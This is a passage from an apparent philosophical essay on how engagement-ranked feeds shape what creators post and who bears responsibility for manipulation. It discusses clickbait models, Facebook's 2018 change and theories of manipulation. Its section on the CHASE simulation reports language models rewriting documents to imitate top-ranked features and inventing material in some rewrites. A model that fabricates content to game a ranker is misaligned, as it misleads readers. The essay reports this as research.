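The result for toxic language went the other way. People who saw more toxic posts thought their network tolerated toxicity less than it really did. Brady suggests that toxic posts usually come with angry replies, which lead users to infer that others disapprove. (Northwestern University quotes him describing the error in the opposite direction, but only Kellogg Insight's version fits this explanation.) An unrepresentative sample misled people on both questions. On toxicity, however, they weren't simply counting posts, as the readers in the models do, and nobody could have predicted their mistake from the proportion of toxic posts alone.

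*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports an earlier set of four experiments, in which 7,295 participants used a simulated social network. Their judgments of what was normal came closer to a simple count of the posts they saw. Participants whose feeds contained too many moral and emotional political posts overestimated how normal it was to post such things. When a "bridging" algorithm reduced the number of these posts, participants underestimated how normal some of them were.

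On Bluesky, the redesigned feed cut exposure to toxic and outraged posts compared with the engagement feed, and it helped people estimate more accurately how acceptable toxic posts were. People with the redesigned feed also reported enjoying Bluesky more after the election than people with the engagement feed did. It is less clear whether better representation caused these effects. Kellogg Insight reports that the feed only turned down the loudest accounts, regardless of content, but Northwestern University reports that it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. If Northwestern's account is right, some of the improvement may have come from filtering by tone. Bluesky's users also lean left, and eight weeks around an election isn't an ordinary period.

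The experiment matters for sincere posts only if some of the extreme ones were sincere, which the researchers didn't measure. Some indirect evidence suggests they were. According to MediaCat's *Study*, Alexander Bor and Michael Bang Petersen of Aarhus University found in 2022 that people who are hostile in political discussions online are equally hostile offline. That counts against the idea that they fake their anger for the algorithm. But Bor and Petersen also describe them as driven by status, so a hostile poster may mean every word without having chosen his words to show anyone good reasons, and few of these posts can have been much like the pharmacist's.

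The Bluesky results also weaken the bookseller reply. Hardly anyone in the experiment engaged with the extreme posts, even when the engagement feed showed more of them. A small group did most of the posting and reacting, and the ranking showed everyone else what that group responded to. A bookseller who filled her window on the advice of a dozen regulars wouldn't be tracking her customers' judgment. Rankers that predict each user's own reactions, as X's does, should have less of this problem, though they still learn most from the people who react most.

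### Post A alone, and post A in ninth place

When the ranker shows post A once, among unrelated posts, to a woman who takes both medicines, it doesn't manipulate her in the ordinary sense. The post gives her a reason to believe the warning and a reason to ring her doctor, and it doesn't bypass her judgment. The ranker therefore doesn't meet Pepp and colleagues' explanatory condition. Klenk's definition still counts the ranker as manipulative if it would have shown her the cat just as readily, but only with respect to her likes, shares and replies. This gives her little to complain about, since the warning may have saved her a hospital visit.

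The verdict can change when the same post is the ninth warning in a row. If the ranker chose it because the eight earlier stories had frightened the user, and frightened people react whether or not a warning gives reasons, then the post appears there partly because it bypasses her judgment. That meets the explanatory condition, and the manipulation is in the selection and order of the posts.

The number of warnings can't establish this without evidence about the user. A researcher could check whether people like her react as strongly when the explanation and link are missing. The researcher could also check whether they overestimate how common dangerous combinations are more than similar people who use a chronological feed do. A nurse who gives out medicines all day might read the same nine posts in the same order and come away with an accurate idea of the risks and a useful list of combinations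 to avoid.

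## When people change what they post to suit the ranking system

The pharmacist and the man behind post B write what they would have written anyway, and the ranker determines who sees it. But two years of watching her statistics have changed how the teacher writes.

Suppose a mild version of post C begins "Fewer of my pupils finish a book than when I started teaching." For the user in the worked example, the fictional platform's ranker predicts a like with probability 0.08, a share with probability 0.01 and a reply with probability 0.006. The mild version scores 0.08 + 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.30, and the alarmed version scores 40% more, at 0.42. If the platform cuts the weight of a reply from 20 to 1, the scores fall to 0.186 and 0.23, and the alarmed version still scores 24% more. The mild version scores higher only if the platform also cuts the weight of a share from 10 to below 1.2.

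The teacher never sees these scores. She sees how many people viewed each post, and the alarmed ones have the higher numbers.

### Changing the creators or changing who they are

The teacher's case is an example of adaptation, in which a creator changes what she makes because of how the ranker and the audience rewarded her earlier posts. A feed can also fill with alarm without anyone adapting, through the selection of creators rather than of single posts. Some people have always written alarming posts, and if they gain reach while calmer people get discouraged and stop posting, the mix of creators changes even though no individual does.

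The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017) that industry money can bias a whole field by selecting among scientists, without corrupting any of them. Honest scientists disagree about methods, and some methods happen to favour a company's product. The company funds the scientists who already use those methods. The money helps them publish more, and a field that rewards productive researchers gives them better jobs and more students, so their methods spread.

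One historical case involves drugs for irregular heartbeats. Many cardiologists judged the drugs by whether they suppressed the irregular beats, believing this would prevent sudden deaths. Others thought trials should count the deaths. Drug companies could support the cardiologists who looked at heartbeats without asking anyone to change a result. In a large trial reported in 1989, patients on two of the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

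A ranker can do to creators what the companies did to cardiologists, using reach instead of money. Suppose 100 teachers post about reading. Twenty of them naturally open with alarm and 80 open calmly, and the ranker gives an alarmed post 300 views and a calm one 100. Alarmed posts are then 20% of posts but get 43% of views. Over a year, none of the teachers change how they write, but half of the calm ones and two of the alarmed ones stop posting. That leaves 18 alarmed teachers out of 58, so the share of alarmed posts has risen to 31% of posts and 57% of views.

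Now suppose that ten of the forty remaining calm teachers also learn to open with alarm. Alarmed posts then make up 48% of the supply. Selection accounts for 11 percentage points of the 28-point rise, and adaptation accounts for 17. Someone who sampled the feed at the beginning and end of the year would see only the total. To separate the two, a researcher has to follow the same accounts over time and record which ones stop posting.

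The audience can produce a similar effect even when the set of posts is fixed. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio model a service that ranks news items by popularity and gives extra weight to shares. In the model, people with extreme views share more than moderates do, and they share items close to their own position. Giving shares more weight therefore moves extreme items up the ranking and increases engagement, misinformation and polarization. The model does not cover what happens once news producers notice which items did well.

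### A game between creators

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) analyses that next step as a game. Each creator decides how much quality and how much gaming to put into a post. Both raise engagement, and gaming does so with less effort, but users benefit from quality and dislike gaming. The platform shows each user the most engaging post among those she would rather see than leave the platform. A creator earns a fixed reward if the platform picks his post, but he spends the effort of making it either way.

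In a made-up example, each unit of quality or gaming adds 1 to a post's engagement. A unit of quality takes the creator 1 unit of effort, and a unit of gaming takes 0.2. The user's benefit is 1 + quality − gaming, so a post made with no effort is worth 1 to her. She leaves if her benefit falls below zero.

A creator who wants an engagement of 5 can't reach it through gaming alone, because the user's benefit would be 1 − 5 = −4 and she would leave. The post that takes the least effort and still keeps her has 2 units of quality and 3 of gaming. It takes 2 + 0.6 = 2.6 units of effort and gives her a benefit of 1 + 2 − 3 = 0. A post with 5 units of quality and no gaming would give her a benefit of 6, but would take the creator 5 units of effort.

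| Engagement | Cheapest post | Cost | Benefit to user | Cost using quality alone | Benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | quality 0, gaming 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | quality 1, gaming 2 | 1.4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | quality 2, gaming 3 | 2.6 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | quality 3, gaming 4 | 3.8 | 0 | 7 | 8 |

Quality and gaming rise together down the table. The first unit of gaming uses up the user's initial goodwill. After that, a creator has to add a unit of quality for each extra unit of gaming to keep the user from leaving. Immorlica and colleagues prove more generally that when all users tolerate gaming equally and gaming takes effort, among the posts that creators make in equilibrium, one with more gaming never has lower quality.

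This is a fair description of post C. The first line gets people to read the body, which gives them a reason to put up with the first line. It is also a reason not to treat signs of gaming as signs of a bad post, since the creators with the most to offer may be the ones who can use the most alarm without driving readers away.

If the platform picked posts at random, effort would bring creators no extra reach, so they would make no effort, and the user in the invented case would get a benefit of 1 from every post. Under engagement ranking, creators work harder but she benefits less, because any post with an engagement of 1 or more gives her no benefit. Immorlica and colleagues show that engagement ranking always leaves users worse off than random recommendation if all users are equally tolerant of gaming and get some value from posts made without effort. If those posts have no value to them,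 users get no benefit under either system.

Making gaming harder can lower the quality of posts. If each unit of gaming takes 0.2 units of effort, a creator who spends 2.6 units of effort produces 2 units of quality and 3 of gaming. If each unit of gaming takes 0.5 instead, the same effort produces 1.4 units of quality and 2.4 of gaming. The creator still needs gaming to compete, so he spends more effort on it and has less left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms might improve quality by publishing their formulas, since creators would then waste less effort working out how to game them.

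That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that gaming takes less effort than quality. If the effort needed per unit of gaming rose above 1 in the invented case, the creator would do best to put all 2.6 into quality. A mild penalty for clickbait could therefore reduce quality, while a severe one could improve it. Publishing the formula may also help creators who have no interest in quality. Post B's creator is one of them, and he won't use the effort he saves by reading X's weights to check his stories.

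When users differ in how much gaming they tolerate, creators aim at different groups and compete less for each. In one family of examples where creators can game the ranking for free, the average quality users receive is at most 1 divided by the number of groups (0.1 with ten groups), compared with 2/3 if the platform ranked by quality. Engagement can also be lower than if the platform ranked by quality alone. This fits Cunningham's report that platforms keep more users when they predict quality as well as engagement, though in the model the benefit comes from changing what creators make.

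Immorlica and colleagues tested the link between gaming and quality using survey data that Milli and colleagues had collected from 1,730 Twitter users. They used readers' ratings of how angry a tweet's writer seemed as a proxy for gaming, and the number of likes as a proxy for quality. The rank correlation between the two was 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. It was 0.09 and 0.14 for political tweets, and 0.05 and almost zero for other tweets.

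These correlations have the predicted sign, but they only weakly support the model. Likes are a form of engagement, and anger may attract them directly. The same correlations would then appear even if angry tweets were no better than calm ones, or somewhat worse.

The game also assumes users know what a post is worth to them before they look at it. In a scrolling feed, the first line can draw a reaction by itself, so a creator needs less quality than the table requires. This is roughly how post B survives.

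### Effort when the platform learns slowly

*Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, by Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, shows that rewarding only what benefits users may not be enough to solve the problem. Their model has no gaming, and the platform learns directly from how much users benefit. Creators post repeatedly and care about future recommendations, but less about more distant ones. At each step, the platform chooses a creator based on his record, before it knows how good his new post is. With standard learning algorithms, creators' effort shrinks towards zero in the long run.

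The reason is that an algorithm with a long record to go on gives little weight to each new observation. A creator pays the full cost of a good post today, and in return his chance of being chosen later rises only slightly. In a simple version, where the cost of a post is the square of its quality, quality can't exceed

*η* × *β* ÷ (1 − *β*)

where *η* is the learning rate, or how strongly the algorithm responds to new evidence, and *β* is how much the creator values the next round relative to this one. If *β* is 0.9, the ceiling is 9 times the learning rate. Learning rates often fall with the square root of the number of rounds, so the ceiling would be 0.9 after 100 rounds, 0.09 after 10,000 and 0.009 after a million. For comparison, a post of quality 1 costs as much as one recommendation is worth.

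Hu and colleagues also design algorithms that punish creators for low quality. Creators then risk losing recommendations, so their effort no longer fades over time, though it is lower when more creators compete.

In this model a creator coasts on his reputation, which is nearly the opposite of the teacher's problem. She responds to her numbers because they change quickly when she changes her first line. The model's delay also depends on the assumption that the platform cannot judge a post before showing it. A ranker that could read a new post and recognize that its claims were well supported would reward the effort at once, if the platform gave that any weight.

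### What likes and views teach people

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues examined whether Twitter users adapt what they post to the response it gets. They trained software to recognize moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. When a user's outraged tweets drew more likes and shares than usual, that user tended to express more outrage afterwards.

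The day-to-day change was small. Someone who usually got five likes and shares, but got ten for an outraged tweet, would be expected to express about 2–3% more outrage the next day. Selection can't explain the pattern, because the researchers followed the same people over time. A running news story might explain it, since it could keep both a user and her followers angry for several days. The researchers removed this problem in two experiments, with 240 participants in total, by controlling the feedback on a simulated platform. Participants again posted more outrage when it brought them more approval.

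In ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was common, users responded less to feedback on their own tweets and seemed to copy the tone around them instead. A ranker can therefore influence creators through the posts it shows them as well as through the reactions it brings them. The teacher may have learned to sound alarmed partly from the successful teachers at the top of her own feed.

People gave the likes in this study, and they would have given some of them in a chronological feed too. The ranker shows outraged posts to more people, which brings those posts more likes. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranker favoured angry tweets, so it probably strengthened the learning, but nobody has measured how much of the learning would have happened without it.

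Field experiments show that attention affects how much people post, but they provide less evidence on whether it changes the posts. In a 2013 study, Olivier Toubia and Andrew Stephen added followers to a random set of Twitter users and compared their posting with that of a control group. They concluded that most users cared more about how others saw them than about the pleasure of posting. In *The Impact of Social Nudges on User-Generated Content for Social Network Platforms* (2023), Zeng, Dai and colleagues report an experiment with about a million creators on a video service, some of whom could receive messages from other users encouraging them to make more videos. The messages immediately raised the number of videos by about 13% without changing video quality.

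Money can't fully explain why people change what they post. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, cite evidence from Reddit that anonymous creators respond strongly to attention even when it is unlikely to bring them money or a reputation. For creators who do earn money, reach brings in income indirectly, through sponsors. Chen and colleagues quote a forecast that sponsors would provide 59% of American social media creators' revenue in 2026, while platforms would provide only about 24%. If a platform stopped paying per view, it would remove the most direct incentive behind post B, but creators would still have reasons to seek views.

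Creators don't necessarily learn to post negative content. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) examined news on Facebook in six countries and found that a negative tone made no difference to sharing and reduced reactions and comments. Negative posts drew between 6% and 25% of all engagement with news, depending on the country, the type of engagement and assumptions about how much news is political. The effect of tone varied in size and even direction between outlets.

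This seems to conflict with the success of rage bait in the study by Shin and colleagues, but a post can be negative without mocking or insulting anyone, as a report of a flood is. The audience also matters. A creator whose followers dislike gloom will learn from her statistics to avoid it, so knowing that a platform ranks by engagement isn't enough to tell which way creators will adapt.

### Political parties after Facebook's 2018 change

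In January 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". The new formula gave more weight to how likely a post was to draw a reaction or a comment, and the company said it would show people more from friends and family and less from businesses and the media. An angry-face reaction initially had a weight of five, but Facebook lowered this in stages to zero by October 2020. These details come from a Washington Post article carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), which draws on internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed.

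One of the documents, from April 2019, describes a research trip to the European Union. Mainstream parties in several countries complained of a structural incentive to attack their opponents. The social media team of an unnamed Polish party said its posts had gone from a roughly even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported from the documents that some parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

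If the account is accurate, this is adaptation with unusually clear evidence of motive, because the people who changed their posts said why. But they had a reason to give that explanation, since a party that has turned nasty would rather blame an algorithm than its own strategists. Outsiders can't check the figure against the party's posts without knowing which party it was.

The analyst Dominik Batorski examined the main Polish parties' official pages for the newspaper, and his results are mixed. Both positive and negative messages did well before 2018, but afterward negative ones were more likely to get a high number of shares. However, Civic Platform, the main opposition party, seems to have turned negative in 2015, after losing elections and years before the change. Law and Justice, the governing party, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Its harsher material may have appeared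 elsewhere, since Batorski notes that much of the parties' fighting took place on pages they didn't officially run.

Part of what the parties complained about may be selection, with the ranking favoring parties whose style already suited it. The far-right Confederation had the largest following of any Polish party on Facebook, with 664,000 followers, but only 11 seats in parliament. Its head of social media told the newspaper that the party was good at emotional messages, and he had few complaints about the ranking. The party formed in late 2018, so there is no earlier period to compare, and its style may have already suited the formula or been designed for it from the start. Facebook's later cut to the weight of angry reactions had made little difference to the party.

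Evidence from the United States is ambiguous in the same way. According to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, researchers found that shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, even though the Democrats posted more often. The researchers thought the ranking change was a possible cause but said it was difficult to be sure. A gap like this could appear even if no local party changed what it posted.

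Whole categories of posts can gain in the same way. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) reports that the 2018 change had an immediate, very large and lasting effect on the political share of users' feeds. It suggests that political posts survived the general cut to posts from pages because they start the sort of conversation the new formula rewarded. People needn't have written those posts with the formula in mind.

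Germano and colleagues also use surveys in Italy and the United States to link the 2018 change to more extreme and hostile political views. Their evidence is about people who used Facebook or got political information online, so it can't show whether parties changed their posts, or whether any such changes caused the effect on voters.

### Language models in the creators' place

Since real creators respond to elections, rivals and the news as well as to rankings, some researchers have turned to simulation. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, had language models play both the ranker and the creators. The setting is AI search, where a model ranks documents to answer a question, and not a social feed. Each of the 20 rounds had the same steps:

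1. A language model ranked the five to ten documents competing to answer each question.
2. A statistical model found which of 25 features, such as length, headings and the number of quotations, best separated the top tenth of documents from the rest.
3. A second language model rewrote some of the others, about 29% per round on average, to bring them closer to the winners on the five most important features. Its instructions told it to keep the facts unchanged.
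4. At intervals, a third model from a different company scored the documents for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

The researchers then measured the correlation between a document's resemblance to the winners and its quality. After 20 rounds, this correlation had fallen in all six subject areas, by between 0.018 and 0.107. It was modest to begin with and stayed positive throughout.

When the rewriting model aimed at the winners' features, the correlation fell by 0.047 for shopping questions, 0.065 for debate questions and 0.104 for news. When it aimed at randomly chosen features instead, the correlation barely changed for shopping and debate questions and fell by 0.036 for news. So most of the drift seems to come from imitating winners rather than from rewriting alone.

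The documents mostly didn't get worse; their average quality barely changed in several areas and rose in shopping. But the features that helped documents rank well became a less reliable sign of quality, because mediocre documents had acquired them too. If the same happened on social media, an alarmed first line, which might once have shown that a writer had something urgent to say, would come to show that she had studied how her posts performed. Readers who still took it as a sign of urgency would be mistaken, though no single post would have caused the mistake.

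The simulation includes adaptation but no selection, because losing documents never drop out. The simulated creators also learn exactly which features the winning documents share, and they never tire or refuse. Gao and colleagues checked 3,472 of the rewrites and found invented material in 3.4% of them. A person under the same pressure could be more scrupulous than the model or much less so.

### Who is the source of the teacher's alarm?

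Only the first line of post C is in dispute. On Noggle's account, the teacher doesn't manipulate her readers with it, because she isn't trying to make them believe or feel anything she thinks is mistaken. She would presumably go back to the mild opening if it reached as many people, which also sets her apart from the man behind post B. On Klenk's account, the line is probably manipulative in his weak sense, because she uses it to get a reaction from readers and only slightly to show them a reason. The rest of the post isn't manipulative.

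The explanatory condition is met if the teacher's first line is there partly because it tends to bypass people's judgment. This can be true without her knowing it. She tried various openings and kept the alarmed ones because they did better. If they did better because frightened parents shared them before thinking, then that tendency is part of the reason the line is there, even though she saw only a higher number. Like Pepp and colleagues' imaginary engineer, who didn't foresee what his software would promote, she may not understand why her first line works.

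But alarm might only get people's attention and leave them to judge the post for themselves. Readers may also treat "an entire generation" as ordinary exaggeration. A researcher could test this by showing similar readers the same post with each opening. The condition would hold if the alarmed version brought more shares from people who hadn't opened the full post, or left readers believing in a steeper decline than the teacher describes. It wouldn't hold if the extra readers went on to read the body and came away with an accurate idea of her classroom.

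Learning what holds an audience's attention need not make a speaker a manipulator, but it becomes a problem when the feedback doesn't distinguish informing people from merely alarming them. A teacher also learns over the years which openings make a class listen. However, she can see whether pupils are puzzled or frightened, they ask questions, and their homework shows what they understood. View counts record none of this, so someone who relies on them gets the same feedback from an opening that informs people as from one that merely alarms them.

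We can find the source of the line by changing one party at a time. If the same teacher had posted to a chronological feed, the line would probably be milder, though she would still have learned something from her followers' likes. If the same ranker had been paired with the pharmacist, who doesn't look at her numbers, there would be no alarmed line. The ranker can't write, and it has no record of what the teacher would have said otherwise. The teacher had no say in what the ranker rewarded. The line exists because she offered alternatives and the ranker, together with the audience, favoured one of them, so she and the ranker are both sources of it. She alone is the source of the fair account in the body of the post, and the ranker is the main reason a particular stranger sees the post tonight.

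To see why the history matters, suppose a second teacher has opened every post with "We are losing an entire generation" since she joined, has never checked her statistics, and owes her large following to the ranker. Her post is word for word the same as post C. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober gives an example that fits her case. If a school lets only children who read at a certain level into a room, the admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read at that level, but not why any particular child can.

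In the same way, the feed is full of people like the second teacher because the ranking system favors posts that express alarm, but she wrote her line because she is alarmed. The explanatory condition therefore doesn't hold for her writing, though it may hold for the system's selection of her post. For post C, it may hold for both the writing and the selection.

The two posts affect a reader in the same way, but their creators can be judged differently because they would respond differently if the platform stopped rewarding alarm. The second teacher would lose readers and go on writing the same line. The first would probably drift back towards her old openings, which would be good evidence that the reward had been keeping the line in her posts. If she didn't, it may be that two years of describing a catastrophe had made her believe in it more firmly than she did at the start.

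The teacher is also a target of influence. In Chen and colleagues' theory, a platform that wants more and better posts rewards creators with reach, and it will sometimes show viewers a post that isn't worth their time in order to keep its creator working. A platform that did this would be trying to influence her behaviour as well as her readers'. More readers are a real reason for her to write, so the offer looks more like a trade than a trick. It looks less like a trade if she can see only the number of views and takes it to mean that thousands of people found her argument convincing.

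That impression might change if the platform's statistics showed her that most people who share post C never open it to read past the first line. If she then rewrites the opening, the alarm was a habit she learned from poor feedback. If she keeps it because those shares bring in new readers, she has chosen the line for an effect unrelated to her reasons, and her sincerity about the rest of the post is no longer a defense of its opening.

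## Dividing responsibility among the company, the creators and the users

Asking who is responsible for the alarm in post C can mean asking what did the manipulating, who is to blame for it, or who could change it, and the answers can differ.

Suppose researchers find that the teacher's first line spreads because frightened parents share it before thinking. By the explanatory condition, the line and the ranker's selection of it both manipulate those parents. But nobody can sensibly blame the ranker, which doesn't understand right and wrong. The teacher also has a good excuse, as long as she has only seen a number going up. An executive who reads the findings and keeps the formula anyway has no such excuse, even though he didn't write post C and may never see it.

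The people who could change the feed aren't necessarily the ones to blame. The teacher could soften her opening tonight, but her readers would probably see another alarmed post instead. The company could change everyone's feed at once, but it would have to sharply cut the weights on both replies and shares before the mild version outscored the alarmed one. Parents could change the ranker's forecasts by reading posts before sharing them, but only if many parents did so.

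People can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the others. For example, when a company points out that users chose what to click on, it addresses what caused the outcome but not whether the company should have known better.

### Where an intention might be

Most definitions of manipulation require an intention, or at least an attitude, so a critic who calls ranked feeds manipulative has to say who has it. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, considers three possible answers and finds a difficulty with each. His example is Alice, who uses a fictional social network called Sharely. One evening her feed shows her photographs of friends at parties, and she grows unhappy about staying at home. She then sees an advertisement for concert tickets and buys two. The software had learned that people like Alice tend to click on such advertisements after seeing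 such photographs, especially in the evening.

The intention might belong to Telos, the company that owns Sharely. Philosophers disagree about whether companies have intentions, and most theories of group intention reduce it to the intentions of individuals. One could instead attribute to a company whatever intention best explains its decisions and public statements. But companies control their statements carefully, so the statements are poor evidence, and the intentions they reveal are usually too general. The philosophers Nys and Engelen find a manipulative intention in Google's advice to app makers on how to maximize their revenue. Graff replies that the advice doesn't specify what kind of influence Google intends.

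The intention might instead belong to someone who works at Telos, though a company can do things that none of its employees intended. Graff quotes Van de Poel and Royakkers, who point out that a group may be able to foresee a harm that none of its members could reasonably have foreseen. People can't intend an outcome they couldn't foresee, so every employee might truthfully deny having meant to make Alice feel inadequate.

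The remaining candidate is the algorithm. Graff thinks people who want to restrain harmful influence should not make their case depend on software having intentions, because that idea is too controversial.

It is hard to attribute manipulation to the company partly because evidence of its intentions is scarce, but internal documents can supply some. Frances Haugen, for example, disclosed documents that Facebook's staff had written for internal use. If such a document recommended giving replies a heavy weight because angry people stay longer, the intention would be specific enough for manipulation. Graff shows that critics will often be unable to prove an intention, but the company may still have one.

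He has more sympathy for the explanatory condition, since it excludes accidental influence without requiring an intention. But he objects that people often can't explain why a neural network produced a particular output.

This is only partly true of a ranker like X's. The network's forecasts are hard to explain, but the score is a weighted sum of them, so anyone who has the forecasts and weights can work out which forecast put a post at the top. It may remain unclear why the network predicts a reply, but researchers can investigate by altering the post and seeing how the forecast changes.

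### From manipulation to negligence

Graff therefore leaves open whether feeds manipulate and makes a different charge. On his "autonomy risk view", online influence is wrong, unless something outweighs the wrong, when two conditions hold:

1. It predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy.
2. Whoever exerts the influence could refrain from doing so.

He compares the company to a landlord whose neglected building collapses on the tenants. The landlord's intentions don't matter, because he knew or should have known about the danger and did nothing. A critic also doesn't have to prove that a particular user lost any autonomy, because someone who exposes people to asbestos wrongs them even if nobody can tell which of them will get cancer from it.

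Graff defines autonomy as being in charge of one's own life. This requires that a person can act on good reasons and that her choices fit her own commitments and plans. A feed can interfere by presenting bad reasons as good ones or by weakening her ability to tell the difference. It can also tempt her with reasons that are good in themselves but have little to do with what she wants from life. Alice had decided to spend her free evenings learning French. A concert is a reasonable way to spend one of them, but if the feed tempts her every evening when she feels insecure, she will never learn French and may eventually stop thinking of herself as someone who wants to.

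People also play on each other's moods. Graff borrows Noggle's example of someone who describes starving children vividly to make a listener sad enough to take a famine seriously. A decent person does this selectively, for reasons he thinks are important, whereas a feed does it whenever doing so raises a metric. The software may also have better evidence of a user's mood than her friends do. In 2017, *The Australian* obtained an internal Facebook document about using teenagers' activity to work out when they felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook denied using this information to target advertisements.

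A regulator can act on Graff's charge without proving harm to a particular person, and a company can't escape it by dividing up the work so that nobody intends the result. The charge also fits post C, which nobody designed to mislead. If the company has evidence that creators learn from its weights to bypass readers' judgment, and it could use other weights, both conditions hold. Graff thinks a company can bring concern for reasons into such a system only by having human moderators filter the results. But a language model can now rate how well a post supports its claims, so companies have more ways to reduce the risk than he allows.

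However, the size of the risk depends on the comparison. Graff's argument requires that people be better able to exercise autonomy when they aren't using social media than when algorithms choose what they see. But photographs of parties could make Alice just as insecure in a chronological feed. Someone who objects to the ranker, and not to social media in general, has to compare it with another feed, and the choice of baseline matters as much here as it does for amplification. Graff presents his examples as illustrations, not as proof that the harm occurs, and he acknowledges that research on social media and self-esteem is somewhat inconclusive.

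A charge of negligence also misses differences in how badly people behave. It covers both the man behind post B and a sincere person who posts in haste, because both expose readers to an avoidable risk. It also covers both a company that never examined its reply weight and one that studied the weight, learned that it worked by provoking people, and raised it. The second company does something worse than neglecting a building, because it deliberately uses people's weaknesses, which is ordinarily called manipulation. Graff's charge therefore works better as an addition to the charge of manipulation than as a replacement for it.

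Both charges are about wrongs to individual users. Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, argue that this focus misses effects that are small for each person but significant at scale. Suppose posts like the teacher's make 200,000 parents slightly more pessimistic about schools. None of them has much to complain about, but together they may vote out a school board. Benn and Lazar argue that no individual has a claim to one cumulative outcome over another, so people have to decide collectively which outcome they want. Proving that a company was negligent doesn't settle that decision.

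### Manipulation without a manipulator

In a 2014 essay, the philosopher Allen Wood argued that a social system can manipulate people even if nobody in it is manipulating them, and he applied this to advertising and the market. In the case of post C, engineers reward replies, the teacher repeats what works, and parents share what frightens them. On Wood's view, these practices together could manipulate the parents even if nobody set out to.

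Marcia Baron replies that we should name the advertisers. A client pays for an advertisement and an agency designs it to influence people, and neither should be able to avoid responsibility by blaming "the system".

Her reply works well for advertising and for post B, since the man behind it chose his closing question for its effect. It is harder to name a manipulator for post C, because the teacher believes what she writes and the engineers may have expected the reply weight to encourage conversation. But Wood's view needs a limit, because a housing shortage also pushes people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, and it would be odd to call every such pressure manipulation. The explanatory condition could provide that limit, because Pepp and colleagues wrote it to cover institutions as well as people and machines. Under that condition, the arrangement would manipulate parents only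 if it works the way it does partly because working that way tends to bypass their judgment.

Wood and Baron could both be right about the same system at different times. When Facebook changed its formula in January 2018, perhaps nobody there expected it to reward attacks on political opponents. If the new ranking manipulated voters, it may have done so at first without a manipulator. By April 2019, an internal document had recorded the parties' complaints. From then on, some people at the company knew about the problem, and Baron could ask who had the power to fix it.

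Klenk argues in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* that an injustice explains manipulated behaviour. On this view, a parent could be manipulated by a feed even if nobody at the company had acted manipulatively. But a critic would still have to identify an injustice, and post C doesn't contain an obvious one.

### Small contributions to a large result

A parent who reacts to post C makes almost no difference by herself. Suppose the fictional platform forecasts a user's reactions from the behaviour of 100,000 people like her. Of these, 7,000 liked the alarmed version, 1,500 shared it and 1,000 replied. If one fewer person had replied, the forecast of a reply would have been 0.00999 instead of 0.01, and the score would have been 0.4198 instead of 0.42. The mild version, which scores 0.30, would have ranked higher only if at least 601 of the 1,000 people who replied had not done so.

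The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the term "distributed morality" for cases in which many acts that are harmless or nearly harmless add up to a good or bad result. He proposes holding everyone in the network responsible for a bad result by default, whatever they intended, so that everyone has a reason to prevent it. This resembles strict liability, under which a manufacturer may have to pay for the harm a defective product causes even if it took every care.

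Floridi's proposal would give the company a reason to study its weights, the teacher a reason to find out what her numbers mean, and parents a reason to read before sharing. But it barely distinguishes a parent who shared one post from a company whose formula multiplies everyone's shares by ten. If all 1,500 people who shared the post hear that they are responsible, many may decide that their own part hardly matters. Distributed morality also doesn't fit post B well, because publishing an unchecked accusation against nurses is wrong in itself.

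The political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to tell who is responsible for the results. People tend to blame either whoever is in charge or the whole group. Thompson was dissatisfied with both answers and preferred to ask whether each official had contributed to the outcome, and whether she could claim ignorance or compulsion as an excuse. He didn't accept the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing.

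Suppose an engineer at the fictional platform knows that a heavy reply weight keeps people using the service. An analyst knows that replies are getting angrier, and a colleague who works with creators knows that they are copying the most successful posts. None of them could predict post C alone, but someone who knew all three facts could. Asking Thompson's questions would lead to the person whose job was to combine such facts or, if the company had no such job, to the managers who did not create it. Thompson later argued for designing organizations so that particular people have this kind of duty.

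This works inside the company because its managers can assign duties to its employees. It is less useful for the teacher and the parents, who don't belong to any organization that could have told them to share what they had noticed with each other.

In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz considers cases in which individual contributions make no difference, such as the Allied bombing of Dresden, where so many aircraft took part that the absence of one crew would hardly have mattered. He argues that each crew member is still accountable for the destruction, because each intentionally did his part in what they did together.

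An engineer on the ranking team is similarly accountable for the team's work, even if a colleague would have chosen the same weights. The teacher isn't part of any joint plan to alarm parents, and neither is a parent who shares her post. But if a group of parents agreed to spread frightening posts before a school board election, each member would be accountable for the whole campaign, even though one share adds only 0.0001 to a post's score. Kutz's principle is harder to apply to harms that nobody organizes, such as pollution from millions of cars, and users mostly influence a ranker without coordinating.

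### Blame is not a fixed amount

A party isn't necessarily less to blame because others are to blame too. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman calls assuming otherwise the "pie fallacy". If a bank clerk carelessly leaves the safe open and a thief empties it, the clerk's mistake doesn't make the thief less guilty. The man behind post B is as much at fault for spreading an unchecked story on a ranked feed as he would be for shouting it in a market square, and any blame the company deserves for rewarding the story is additional.

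Causes don't always divide into shares either, because some of the extra replies to post B required both the ranker and the users' bad temper.

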